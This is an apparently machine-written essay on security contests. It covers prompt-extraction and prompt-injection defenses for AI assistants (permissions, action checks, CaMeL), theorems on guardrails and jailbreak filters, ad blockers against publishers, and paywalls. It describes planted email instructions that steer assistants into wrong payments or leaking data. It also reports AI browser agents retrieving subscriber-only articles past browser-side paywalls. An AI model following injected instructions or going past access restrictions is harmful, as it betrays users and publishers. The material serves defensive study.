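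Even the bound of 1 in 5,000 holds only for attacks drawn from the same source. The attempts were not independent, since each round built on earlier ones, and every attack was a single message. The sample does not include new kinds of attack, such as one spread over a long conversation, so the test puts no limit on how often they would succeed.

The check also has a known gap. Both it and the scoring program look for exact pieces of the hidden text, so a reply that gave away a secret in another form would pass the check and go uncounted, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment was therefore almost certain to count zero leaks. But exact matching also makes the check stronger than its test results suggest, because if the code is correct, no reply can contain the exact secret, whatever the attacker writes. This guarantee covers every attack, but it doesn't stop a reply from revealing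 the same information in other words.

Layered heuristic defenses also performed better than the researchers' main conclusion suggests. Without the output check, the combination of all the others leaked in 23 of 5,000 attempts, but the worst score was 0.10. Each secret was worth 0.30, so no secret came out word for word, although every one of those defenses had failed on its own. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing and that the paper recommends, so an independent replication would be useful. Their simplest advice, which does not depend on the numbers, is that developers should keep secrets out of the prompt, because a model cannot reveal a password it never received.

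### Permissions, blocked actions and CaMeL

Withholding a password from the model is one of several limits that hold no matter how badly the model behaves. David C recommends focusing on such limits, which ordinary code enforces, instead of trying to keep malicious text away from the model.

The simplest limit is a fixed set of permissions. If an assistant can read email but has no tool for sending it, no message can make it send any, though the user then has to send her own replies. The assistant can still mislead her. A planted instruction might make it give the wrong account number when it summarizes an invoice, and she might then pay the wrong person herself.

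Permissions can also depend on whose text the model is reading. Under a rule that David C passes on from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model processing a party's text should have only that party's privileges. A stranger can't open the user's files, so an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. The rule works only if the restriction lasts as long as the email stays in the prompt. The restriction prevents many useful tasks, such as answering a customer's question from the company's private records.

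A developer who wants to allow more can have a program inspect each action and block those that break a rule. A rule against payments over $100 guarantees that no larger payment goes out, but an attacker could still obtain one for $99, or ten of them unless the developer also limits the total. The program could ask the user to approve every payment, but people who see many such requests tend to stop reading them. An attacker usually needs several tries, so David C suggests recording failed actions, such as blocked payments, as an early sign of an attack.

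CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, comes closest to a parameterized query. Suppose a user asks her assistant to find the date of a party in the caterer's latest email and add it to her calendar. A language model that sees only her request writes a short program to fetch the email, extract the date and create a calendar entry. A second language model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the date. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks each action against the developer's rules. If the email also contains a request for the user's contacts, the request has no effect, because the program has no step that sends contacts and the model that read the email cannot add one.

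CaMeL therefore separates the choice of actions from untrusted data. Like the author's name in the library search, the caterer's email can fill a blank in the plan but not change the plan. The email can still supply a false date. False data is more dangerous when the blank is, say, the address to which the assistant will send a private document. Because CaMeL records where data came from, a rule can forbid sending the document to an address found in an outsider's email, or require the user's approval.

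CaMeL's protections make it less flexible. A user cannot ask it to do whatever the caterer's email requests, because CaMeL must have a plan before it reads the email. Developers also have to write rules for every tool, and rules that are too strict will interrupt the user constantly. In the designers' own tests on AgentDojo, a collection of tasks for AI assistants, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system.

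If the code is correct and the developer has chosen the right rules, these limits cover even attacks that nobody has invented yet. In this respect they resemble a cryptographic guarantee more than a heuristic defense, though they need no hardness assumption. They ensure only that certain actions will not happen, not that the model will otherwise behave well.

Limits placed around a model also do little against jailbreaks, where the harm comes from the answer itself. Code can count dollars or compare addresses, but nobody can give it a definition of a dangerous answer. Shafi Goldwasser, who helped prove the undetectable-backdoor theorem, makes a similar complaint about developers' talk of aligning models with human values. In Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), she says that "human values seem to be a moving target".

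### Can a finite set of guardrails stop every prompt?

Some researchers have tried to prove that perfect guardrails are impossible. In a June 2026 news release, *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev states that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives the full argument, which extends Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that any consistent, finite set of mathematical rules rich enough to include arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

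Vassilev's unprovable statements have the form "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a prompt that a company's policy blocks. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, since anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless words. The statement must therefore be true for infinitely many blocked prompts.

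Suppose that a checker, a program that verifies proofs, could confirm the claim for some x. Someone could then write a program that searches all blocked prompts and all proofs until the checker accepts a proof of the claim for some prompt, and then outputs that prompt. This search program would contain a fixed search routine and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down, or 20 bits when n is a million. For large n, the search program is much shorter than n bits. But it outputs x, and the checker has confirmed that no program that short can output it. This contradiction shows that the checker can never confirm the claim for any prompt, even though the claim is often true.

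So far the argument follows a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Vassilev then infers that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this does not follow. A guardrail can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and the proof itself takes x from the set of prompts that the policy already blocks. A guardrail that refuses everything is a simple counterexample, since it has a single rule and no prompt gets past it. Any valid theorem of this kind must require the model to stay useful, and Vassilev's does not.

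The argument has a further difficulty with real models, whose prompts have a maximum length and are therefore finite in number. Once n is large enough, every prompt has a program of n bits or fewer. The claim about program length is then false for every prompt, so no unprovable truth remains. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying his theorem because the checker cannot prove a false claim, but no checker should be able to. His more practical observation, that nobody could test every prompt that fits in a modern model, is correct and does not depend on Gödel's results.

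Even a sound proof that every useful guardrail can be defeated by some prompt would not show how hard that prompt is to find. Every AES message can be decrypted with the right key, but AES is considered secure because the key is too hard to find. Vassilev acknowledges that his proof gives attackers no method for finding such a prompt. He recommends that companies constantly search for new attacks, update their guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage when one succeeds, so that finding a new attack takes more resources than attackers have. This advice is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from experiments in which attackers succeeded easily. The theorem does not show how much any update would increase the resources they need.

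### Filters weaker than the model

Many companies screen prompts with a separate filter because they can update it quickly without retraining the model. The filter has to be smaller and faster than the model, or it would add too much to the cost of each answer. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under a cryptographic assumption, for some language models no filter much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. Unlike Vassilev, they require the filter to let innocent prompts through, which rules out a filter that refuses everything.

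The theorem shows that someone could build a malicious model, together with matching prompts, that a weak filter could not make safe. This is narrower than Quanta Magazine's report that the result should hold for any filter-based system, now or in the future. In *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture Greg Gluch gave at MIT, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) stress that the theorem does not prove an arbitrary deployed model is already open to jailbreaks. Like the theorem on undetectable backdoors, this result matters to anyone who buys a model from a supplier they do not trust. For an honestly trained model, it does not establish whether such prompts exist or how hard they would be to find.

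Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but say that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have become real ones before. In 2016, a thief took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network by using a flaw that had once looked like a theoretical curiosity. This is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, but it does not show that today's models have the weakness.

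### Detecting a bad input or repairing the answer

A filter can only accept or reject a prompt. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) asked whether a defender could do better by working out a good answer instead. They describe a three-round exchange between parties with limited computing power. The defender trains a model and shows it to the attacker, the attacker sends inputs meant to fool it, and the defender responds. A defender using detection flags inputs on which the model may be wrong, while one using mitigation can do more work after seeing the inputs and correct the answers. Either defense must also leave the model accurate on ordinary inputs, so the defender can't simply flag everything.

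Gluch and Goldwasser proved that a classification task allows mitigation exactly when it allows detection. Mitigation gives detection because a defender who can work out the correct label for a suspicious photograph can compare it with the model's label. A photograph has only one correct label, so if the two differ, the model is wrong and the defender can flag the input.

The comparison fails when a question has many good answers. Two translations of a sentence can differ and both be right, so a disagreement does not show an error. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a generative task, one with many valid outputs, for which mitigation is possible but detection is not. Their proof assumes that several advanced cryptographic tools exist, including encryption that allows computation on data without decrypting it.

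*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), a later version with a third author, explains more about where the difference comes from. In one of the tasks it describes, each question records how far someone has carried a long calculation that has no shortcuts, and a valid answer must carry it further. From step 10,000, for example, the answer must reach at least step 10,100. A model fixed at the end of training cannot contain results from stages that its training never had time to reach, so it fails on late enough questions. Encryption hides the stage, so the defender cannot recognize and flag those questions, but she can still continue the calculation on the encrypted data.

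Mitigation adds little work compared with training. If training takes S steps, mitigation takes about √S more, multiplied by a factor that grows with the size of the problem. For a trillion training steps, this would be about a million times that factor. In another version of the result, which counts examples instead of computing steps, about a thousand new examples are enough to defend a model trained on a million. The comparison favors mitigation in one respect, because the version that counts steps applies only if the fixed model uses much less than √S steps on each question, so the mitigating defender has more computing power when she answers.

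Gluch and colleagues also prove that for any classification task learnable within the computing budget, there is either an attack of about S steps that fools every defender using far fewer than √S steps, or a defense of about S steps that withstands every attacker using far fewer than √S. The researchers call this good news either way, because designers can use the defense if it exists and stop looking if it doesn't. But the theorem does not show which of the two exists for a given task, and the guarantees are weak. At one setting, the attack makes small defenders wrong at least 10 percent of the time, while the defense may still answer a quarter of an attacker's questions incorrectly. The defense may do even worse if it flags those questions at a rate that differs from the normal one by as little as 1 in 20,000.

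It is also unknown whether real language tasks behave like the artificial one. Gluch and colleagues cite experiments in which models that spent longer reasoning about a question were harder to attack, though with exceptions. Their own mitigating defender instead performs a separate calculation and never uses the trained model. They also cite a less encouraging 2022 study of image classification, in which Francesco Croce and colleagues used adaptive attacks to test defenses that do extra computation on each image they receive. Despite the extra computation, none of these defenses was more robust than a fixed model.

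## Ad blockers and the cycle of evasion and repair

Ad blockers have depended for two decades on the kind of constant updating that Vassilev recommends for guardrails. An ad blocker is a program, usually a browser add-on, that removes advertisements from the pages its user visits. In this form of cat-and-mouse security, websites alter their pages to get ads past the blocker, volunteers update its rules, and the websites alter their pages again.

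An ad blocker defends the user against publishers, who run the websites, and ad networks, which fill the sites' advertising space. They are not criminals, and many depend on the income from ads. The roles reverse when a publisher tries to detect blockers and turn their users away, because the blocker then has to get past the publisher's defense.

### Filter lists

When a browser opens a newspaper's page, the page's code tells it to fetch further items, such as photographs, ads and scripts (small programs that run in the page). Many of these come from other companies' servers. Before the browser requests an item, the blocker compares its address with a filter list. The most popular list for blocking ads is EasyList, which Rick Petnel started in 2005. Snyder, Vastel and Livshits (2018), in *Who Filters the Filters*, counted 71,217 rules in it, of three types:

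| Type of rule | What it does | Number in February 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Network rule | Stops the browser from requesting certain addresses | 33,703 |
| Element rule | Hides part of a page, such as a box that contains an ad | 31,389 |
| Exception rule | Allows an address that a network rule would block | 6,125 |

A network rule saves data and keeps the ad company from learning about the visit. An element rule only improves the look of the page, because the browser usually still downloads what the rule hides. Exceptions correct rules that are too broad. If a rule that blocks addresses containing "banner" also removes the photographs from a flag shop's website, a maintainer can add an exception for the shop.

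More than 6,000 people had joined EasyList's forum, but the five most active contributors made 77 percent of the changes to the list. Half of all updates came within about 67 minutes of the previous one. The developers of uBlock Origin, a popular blocker that uses EasyList, write that without such lists their program "is nothing".

Over nine years, contributors added 124,615 rules and removed 52,146. To find out how many rules were still useful, Snyder and colleagues applied each day's list to 10,000 websites for 74 days. About 90 percent of the rules that block requests never matched a request. Their software opened each site's front page and up to three linked pages without logging in, so it would have missed rules that apply only to logged-in users. Even so, much of the list seems to be left over from earlier rounds of evasion and repair.

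### How sites evade and detect blockers

A network rule identifies an ad by its address, so the simplest way to evade it is to move the ad. An ad network can register a new domain name, or the publisher can serve the ad from the server that hosts its own photographs, which a blocker can't block entirely without removing the photographs too. The maintainers then have to write a new or narrower rule.

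Snyder and colleagues found more than 2,000 cases in which a changed address evaded a rule. That is not many for 10,000 websites over 74 days, and they found no significant reaction to new rules among advertisers in general. On most sites, EasyList seems to work partly because advertisers don't try very hard to evade it.

Facebook tried hard to evade ad blockers. Because it runs its own ad network, blockers looked for the word "Sponsored", which Facebook displays with each ad. Facebook responded by changing the code that produces the word, as Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) describe in *AdVersarial*. Readers saw the same label, but a program searching the code could no longer find it. Facebook also hid false "Sponsored" labels in ordinary posts, so a blocker that matched labels too broadly would remove posts by the user's friends, and the user might blame the blocker.

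Publishers can also look for the blocker itself. *Block the blocker* (Gupta and Panda, 2020) describes scripts that place bait resembling an ad in a page or check the height and width of the ads. If the bait or an ad has disappeared or shrunk to nothing, the visitor probably has a blocker. The site can then ask her to turn it off, or refuse to show her the article. Tramèr and colleagues cite a finding that 30 percent of the 10,000 most popular websites used such bait.

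List maintainers can block the detection script, or write an exception that lets the bait load so that the script finds nothing missing. *Ad-Blocking and Counter Blocking* (2016) examined detection scripts on the 5,000 most popular websites and found that at least one of three common browser extensions could already stop half of them. uBlock Origin now blocks "annoying anti-blockers" by default. The blocker has an advantage because it runs on the user's computer and can change any part of a page, including the publisher's script. It loses that advantage if the publisher's server checks whether a reader may see an article before sending it.

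### Recognizing ads by their appearance

Facebook could disguise its labels because blockers read a page's code, while people see only the finished page. Perceptual ad blocking tries to recognize ads by how they look, as people do. Regulators require ads to be recognizable, and many ad networks mark theirs with the small AdChoices logo. Supporters hoped this method would end the cycle of evasion and repair, since a publisher could not hide these signs from a blocker without also hiding them from readers.

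Florian Tramèr, who later led the study of 13 image-classifier defenses, and his colleagues tested this hope on seven detectors. Some came from existing tools, including Percival, which its developers built into the Chromium and Brave browsers. The detector for whole pages was the researchers' own imitation of Sentinel, an unreleased project of the company Adblock Plus. The test material came from ten large news websites:

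| Detector | What it examines | Missed before the attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hashing | Small images, compared with a coarse version of the AdChoices logo | 3 of 41 logos | 100% |
| SIFT | Small images, compared with the logo's edges and corners | 0 of 17 logos | 100% |
| Text recognition | Small images that may contain the word "AdChoices" | 1 of 17 logos | 100% |
| Logo finder | Frames (separate boxes within a page) that may contain the logo | 5 of 29 logos | 100% |
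| Ad classifier | Frames that may contain an ad | 21 of 39 ads | 100% |
| Percival | Larger frames that may contain an ad | 3 of 33 ads | 100% |
| Page detector | Screenshots of whole pages | 6 of 30 ads | 95–100% |

The samples differ, so the table does not show which detector is best. For most of the attacks, Tramèr and colleagues used gradients to find tiny changes to an image, as attackers of other image classifiers do. Changes of at most 2 brightness levels out of 255 defeated the ad classifier and Percival. Average hashing ignores small changes in brightness, but it failed when the researchers added up to three transparent rows and columns of pixels to the logo.

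The page detector was harder to attack. A publisher controls most of the page but not the ads, which come from the ad network, and does not know which ads a visitor will see. The researchers therefore looked for a single pattern that would work on any page. The detector considers 10,647 possible boxes in each screenshot, gives each a confidence between 0 and 1, and reports those above 0.5 as ads. The attack searches for a pattern δ that minimizes

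the sum, over all pages x and boxes b, of max( conf(x with δ, b) − (0.5 − κ), 0 )

where κ is a safety margin. If κ is 0.1, a box with confidence 0.7 adds 0.3 to the sum, while a box at 0.35 adds nothing because it is already safely below the threshold. The search therefore concentrates on the boxes that the detector would still report.

The researchers used 200 screenshots of news pages to produce a 20-kilobyte image that a publisher can repeat across a whole page at 99 percent transparency. Readers barely notice it and can click through it. With the image in place, the detector found none of the ads on 20 pages from other websites. Twenty pages is a small test, but a publisher would only need an image that works on its own pages. It could run the detector on those pages and adjust the image until the detector missed the ads.

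The same method can produce bait that would reveal the blocker to the publisher. A specially made footer caused false alarms on 19 of the 20 pages. In another attack, a Facebook user posts an altered image that makes the detector mistake someone else's post for an ad and hide it. The weakness extends to audio. Tramèr and colleagues added almost inaudible noise to the ads in an audio stream and got them past AdblockRadio, which recognizes ads by their sound.

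### Why the researchers expected publishers to win

Tramèr and colleagues argued that perceptual blockers face essentially "the worst threat model for visual classifiers". The blocker runs on users' computers, so a publisher can download a copy and spend days preparing pages that defeat it. The blocker also has to work while the page is loading, on whatever computer the user has. The researchers' page detector could process about 1.5 screenshots a second, and text recognition delayed some websites by 14 seconds. Percival's developers reported a delay of less than 0.2 seconds, but a stronger defense would take longer. Randomized smoothing, for example, classified 100 noisy copies to produce a quick label, which would take more than a minute at 1.5 screenshots a second.

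A perceptual blocker also has to catch ads without reacting to harmless content, which can damage the page or reveal the blocker's presence. Even a reliable test for altered images would not determine whether to block them, because an altered image could be a disguised ad or bait meant to trigger the blocker. Using several detectors at once offers limited protection, since some of the altered logos that the researchers designed to fool one detector fooled two.

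A neural network that blocks ads is also harder to repair than a filter list. A volunteer can write a new filter rule, and others can read and check it before accepting it. Repairing the network takes another round of adversarial training, which needs far more computation than producing the next attack.

This forecast was based on laboratory attacks rather than on what publishers were doing. The disputes over Chrome and YouTube in 2025 and 2026 did not test it, because they still centered on filter lists. Filter lists also have a lasting advantage, whoever wins this contest, because a perceptual blocker recognizes an ad only after the browser has downloaded it, which is too late to save data or prevent tracking.

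### Chrome's new rules for extensions

Google has altered the contest by changing what Chrome extensions can do. Under the older system, Manifest V2, a blocker could inspect each request as the browser made it and decide whether to stop it. Under Manifest V3, the blocker gives Chrome a set of rules in advance, and Chrome applies them.

Google gives security, privacy and performance as its reasons for phasing out Manifest V2 in *Manifest V2 phase-out begins*. The security concern is real, because an extension that can inspect every request could steal passwords if its owner turned malicious. But Google also sells ads and owns YouTube, and many users and blocker developers suspect that it wanted to weaken ad blocking. Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline* records that Chrome disabled the older extensions for all ordinary users in July 2025 and the last ones were removed from its store on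 31 August 2026.

Developers at first complained that Chrome would accept too few rules, and Google raised the limits. Google now guarantees each extension 30,000 built-in rules and lets extensions share another 300,000. EasyList has about 35,000 network rules, so a user with one blocker stays well below the combined limit.

The new system does not seem to have made blockers worse at removing ordinary ads. *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025) compared the old and new versions of four popular blockers on 114 websites, with ten visits to each. The new versions blocked 0.04 fewer ads per website on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.92). However, the study excluded websites that try to prevent ad blocking, where evasion and repair are most active, and did not measure how quickly a blocker recovers after a website changes its methods.

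Blocker developers report the most trouble with recovery. AdGuard explains in *What happened to Custom filters and Quick Fixes filter* that its Manifest V3 filters are part of the extension. To change a filter, AdGuard has to publish a new version of the extension and wait for Google's store to review it, so a repair can take days to reach users. AdGuard had added a separate "Quick Fixes" filter that its extension could download immediately. Google rejected the extension several times, citing its store's ban on code from outside sources, and AdGuard removed the filter.

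Google lets developers skip review if they change only certain kinds of rules, as Hews explains in *Skip review for eligible changes to extensions*. These "safe" rules include those that block or allow a request, and by Google's count they make up 98 to 99 percent of EasyList. AdGuard planned to use this exemption to send out updates every few hours. Extensions can also download new instructions about which parts of a page to hide. A repair that needs a new script still has to go through full review, and the websites that fight blockers hardest probably require such repairs most often.

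The faster route has not always worked as developers expected. In May 2025, Topciu (2025) reported on behalf of AdGuard, in *Question about skip-review behavior when only rule IDs change in DNR rulesets*, that the store had sent an update for review although only the rules' ID numbers had changed. Earlier, in a comment included in Google's *Resuming the transition to Manifest V3*, AdGuard's technical chief had said he was "very hopeful" that blockers would be able to keep up.

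Users can avoid these restrictions by leaving Chrome. *Agentic AI* (2026) notes that Firefox kept the older interface, so the full version of uBlock Origin still works there, while Brave applies the community's filter lists in the browser itself.

### YouTube's measures and the blockers' replies

YouTube rarely announces its measures against blockers, so users have to infer them from what stops working. In *The latest YouTube error message isn't a bug*, Jacobs describes a week in which many people with blockers couldn't load videos and saw a message that the content was not available. The videos played again once users turned their blockers off. New exceptions in uBlock Origin's lists also appeared to restore playback, which suggests that YouTube had started to react to something the blockers were doing to its video requests.

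In February 2026, YouTube comments and video descriptions disappeared for some people using ad blockers, according to InfoCity's *YouTube reklam bloklayanlara qarşı məhdudiyyətləri sərtləşdirir* (2026). Even subscribers to the ad-free YouTube Premium lost them if they kept a blocker running. Geekweek's *Koniec blokowania reklam na YouTube?* reports that YouTube made no official statement, but that both returned as soon as users disabled the blocker.

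Geekweek also describes a more fundamental measure that YouTube has been testing, in which the server joins the ads to the video and sends both as a single stream. There would then be no separate ad request for a network rule to block, although a blocker could still try to recognize the ads in the stream and skip them. Joining the streams may be expensive and troublesome for YouTube, which could explain why it has relied on simpler measures.

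GoogleWatchBlog's *YouTube* (2026), an opinion piece from March, argues that YouTube has already won because most people lack the skill or patience to keep finding workarounds. They end up watching the ads or paying for Premium, and YouTube can ignore the few who persist. The article cites annual revenue of more than $40 billion but acknowledges that the revenue has other causes, and it gives no figures for how many people stopped blocking ads.

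The argument is also weaker if users don't have to find the workarounds themselves. In July 2026, DuckDuckGo began blocking YouTube's ads by default in its iPhone, Windows and Mac browsers, using uBlock Origin's filter lists, as Gizchina's *This Browser Now Blocks YouTube Ads for Free* (2026) reports. Users only have to install the browser, and DuckDuckGo keeps up with YouTube's changes for them. YouTube still warns on its help page that blocking ads breaks its terms of use and that it may stop playback for people who continue, according to the Swedish website Adblock (2026).

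### How much protection does repeated repair provide?

A simple model illustrates why a defense that keeps failing can still be useful. It is an illustration, not a measurement of any real blocker. Suppose a blocker works on a certain website for u days until the site finds a way around it, and the repair then takes r days. Each cycle lasts u + r days, and the user has protection for u of them, so the protected share of the time is

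u / (u + r)

If a repair takes two days, the results are:

| Days until the next evasion (u) | Days to repair (r) | Share of time protected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 91% |
| 10 | 2 | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% |

The share of time a user is protected depends only on the ratio of u to r. Halving the repair time therefore helps as much as making each repair last twice as long, and it is often easier, because the website decides when to attack next. If a site evades the blocker every two days but the maintainers can restore it in two hours, the user is protected 96 percent of the time. If the same repair has to wait five days for a store review, the figure falls to 29 percent. AdGuard's dispute with Google over updates may therefore matter more than the number of rules Chrome accepts.

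The repair time begins when the evasion does, so it includes the time before anyone notices. A person who suddenly sees an ad knows that the blocker has failed and can report it. She gets no such sign when the same list fails to block a tracker, a script that records her visits. The tracker might collect data for months before a maintainer finds it, and in that case the blocker would protect her far less of the time than she believes.

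Someone also has to write the repair and deliver it. EasyList's frequent updates show that its maintainers are active, but not how long a particular evasion lasts or when a new rule reaches every browser. If the few people who do most of the work stopped, r would grow quickly. Some defenses cannot be repaired because their owner cannot update them after release, such as an alteration to an image that others have already copied.

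Finally, a single failure must do little harm. With u = 20 and r = 2, the blocker fails about 17 times a year and lets ads through on one website for roughly 33 days in total. Most people would accept that. A defense that worked the same 91 percent of the time would not adequately protect a bank account, because a thief needs only one gap and can wait for it. Even ad blockers do not always meet this condition. Some criminals use ad networks to spread malicious software, and a later filter rule will not clean a computer that such an ad has already infected.

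## Paywalls, from hidden text to access control

Publishers who lose advertising income to blockers can charge their readers instead. A paywall limits articles to people who pay, often after letting anyone read a few for free. The publisher is now the defender. Unlike the makers of ad blockers, it can choose either to send an article to everyone and try to hide it from those who haven't paid, or to keep the article on its server until it has checked for a subscription.

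### Three designs

Suppose someone without a subscription opens a 1,000-word article. What she receives depends on the design:

| Design | What an unauthorized reader receives | What the protection rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | All 1,000 words, which the page then covers or cuts short | Her browser carrying out the page's instructions |
| Metered articles | Usually all 1,000 words, which the page covers once she has used up her free articles | The site recognizing her from earlier visits |
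| Verified login | The headline and perhaps a few opening lines | The server's check of her account |

Google warns in *Fix Search-related JavaScript problems*, a help page for website owners, that hiding text the server has already sent "isn't a reliable way to limit access". It added the warning in August 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search On JavaScript-Based Paywalls* (2025).

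*Keeping out the Masses* (Papadopoulos, Athanasakis and colleagues, 2019) examines how a popular meter called Tinypass works. The publisher's page loads a Tinypass script, which looks for a cookie, a small record the site left in the browser on an earlier visit. The script also combines details such as the installed fonts and preferred language into a "fingerprint" that may identify the browser if the cookie is missing. It sends this information to Tinypass's server, which replies with the number of free articles left. The reader can't change the count on the server, but the script that enforces it runs on her computer.

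A publisher could enforce the meter on its server instead, but it would still have to recognize returning readers. It gives free articles to strangers, who have no password or other secret to identify them. If the site fails to recognize a returning reader, that reader gets a new allowance.

### What a verified login protects

The third design uses cryptography at several points. When a subscriber logs in, her browser checks the site's digital signature, and the two sides agree on a key and encrypt everything they send. An eavesdropper on the network therefore cannot read her password or the article. Instead of the password itself, the server can store the result of a deliberately slow calculation on the password and a random value. Someone who steals the database then still has to guess each password, and must repeat the slow calculation for every guess.

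If the password is right, the server gives the browser a session token, a long random number that the browser returns with each later request. The server looks up the token, confirms that the account has a current subscription, and only then sends the article.

A well-made token is practically impossible to guess. The French newspaper Le Monde has 665,000 digital subscribers, according to Digiday's *Le Monde blocked the bots*. If each had an active 128-bit token, an attacker who made a trillion random guesses would find one with probability

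665,000 × 10¹² / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 2 × 10⁻²¹

Passwords are weaker because people choose short ones and reuse them, though the server can limit the number of attempts. Faulty code can also leak articles without anyone breaking the encryption, for example if the publisher's phone app delivers them without checking the account.

None of this stops a subscriber from copying the text. Encryption keeps a message from everyone except its intended recipient, and here the subscriber is the recipient. Her browser has to decrypt the article to display it, and she can then paste it into an email or photograph the screen. She can also share her password with a friend. The publisher can limit how many devices use an account and forbid copying in its terms, but encryption protects the article only until her browser decrypts it.

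### How often paywalls leak

Papadopoulos and colleagues inspected a random sample of 115 sites with paywalls. About 67 percent had "soft" walls, which allow some free reading, and 16 percent had "hard" walls, which allow none. Another 17 percent had hybrids that charge for only some articles. The median soft wall allowed four free articles. To block readers, 48.2 percent of the sites obscured the article, 44.5 percent cut it short, and the rest sent them to a login or subscription page.

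Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to bypass the paywalls of 32 news sites. They got past all 28 soft paywalls, which enforced their limits in the browser, but none of the four hard paywalls, which enforced them on the server. They nevertheless describe every paywall they observed as trivial to circumvent, which contradicts their result for hard paywalls.

Four sites are too few to show that hard walls rarely leak. Even if half of all hard walls leaked, a random sample of four would contain no leaks one time in 16. The better reason to trust hard walls is that readers cannot uncover text they never received. The study's sample may also overrepresent weak walls, because the researchers found sites through lists of known paywall scripts and lists of sites that evasion tools already covered.

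### Why publishers choose leaky walls

Media Operator's *SEO strategies for paywalled content* observes that paywalls work against search engines because they are meant to restrict access. A search engine cannot match an article to a query if it cannot read the text. A publisher can have its server send full articles to Google's crawler, the program that collects pages for the search engine, and extracts to everyone else. To do this safely, the publisher must check that any visitor claiming to be the crawler really is. It is less work to send everyone the full text and hide it on the page.

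Free articles also help people decide whether a newspaper is worth paying for. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite a press report that The Times lost 90 percent of its traffic after putting up a hard paywall. The New York Times, which chose a metered paywall, lost far less. The American Marketing Association's *Before you put up a paywall read this study* (2019) reports that its unique visitors fell by 16.8 percent and its number of heavy users by 57.2 percent. The Marketing Science Institute, summarizing research on the same paywall, reports that visitors fell by 13.1 percent and that the paywall raised total revenue by at least 13.5 percent within two years.

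The New York Times later tested how strict its meter should be. Dhillon and Aral found that changes to the free allowance over seven months reduced reading by 9.9 percent and raised subscriptions by 31 percent, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Online news needs new pay model UMSI study shows*. The newspaper gained more than $230,000 after accounting for lost advertising. It still did not count articles opened from social media, since shared links bring in new readers.

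An invented example shows how a publisher might weigh these effects. Suppose 3,000 people would pay $10 a month for a newspaper if they had no other way to read it, and a fifth of them evade its wall. The newspaper still earns

3,000 × (1 − 0.2) × $10 = $24,000 a month

A perfect paywall would earn $30,000 if the same 3,000 people still wanted to subscribe. But without free articles and shared links, fewer people would discover the newspaper. If only 2,250 wanted to subscribe, it would earn $22,500, less than it does with the leaky paywall. Closing the leaks raises subscription revenue only if it drives away less than a fifth of the would-be subscribers, and the leaky paywall also earns money from advertising shown to free readers.

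A cipher that exposed one message in five would be a failure, because the secrecy of the other messages wouldn't help the customers whose messages leaked. A publisher, by contrast, loses only a subscription fee when someone evades its paywall, and most news is worth less the next day. The publisher can also fix the paywall, as ad blockers update their filter lists, although it can't recall articles that people have already copied.

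### AI crawlers and agents

The example assumes that each person who gets around the paywall reads only for herself. But an AI company can collect an article once and use it to answer questions from many people, some of whom might otherwise have subscribed.

Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has collected web pages since 2007 for a public archive that AI developers use for training. In November 2025, The Atlantic estimated that the archive contained millions of articles from news organizations, including many that charge readers. Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'* quotes The Atlantic's explanation that some sites send the full article before hiding it, and Common Crawl's crawler never runs the code that hides it. Common Crawl's director replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025), denying that the organization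 goes behind paywalls, logs in to websites or evades restrictions. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a site that hides text this way sends the full article to anyone who requests the page. The disagreement is partly about whether taking such text counts as going behind a paywall.

AI assistants also fetch pages while answering questions. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, put test pages on their own servers and asked assistants about them. They saw no sign that the programs OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI use to fetch pages run the scripts on those pages. They did not test paywalls, but a paywall that relies on a script to hide an article would not hide it from a program that doesn't run scripts.

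The Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025) describes how two reporters tried browsers with built-in AI agents in October 2025. OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet both retrieved the full text of a 9,000-word subscriber-only article from the MIT Technology Review, whose site hid the text in the browser. The companies' ordinary chatbots could not retrieve it because MIT Technology Review had blocked their crawlers. The site could not block the AI browsers in the same way because it could not tell them apart from people using Chrome.

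The test covered one article, and the browsers may have changed since. MediaPost's *Pushing Past The Paywall* cites a report that the browsers refused when another outlet later repeated the request. The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg, by contrast, send the text only after a login. But once a subscriber has logged in, an agent in her browser can read whatever she can. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reports that some users give agents the cookies from their own logged-in sessions. The server can check that a visitor has a session token, but it can't tell from the token whether the visitor is a person.

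### How publishers have responded

Publishers have tried technical barriers, agreements and legal action, and some measures combine them:

| Response | What it does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Server-side delivery | Withholds text until the server verifies a login | A technical barrier, supported by cryptography |
| robots.txt | Lists the pages that crawlers should not visit | The crawler operator's consent |
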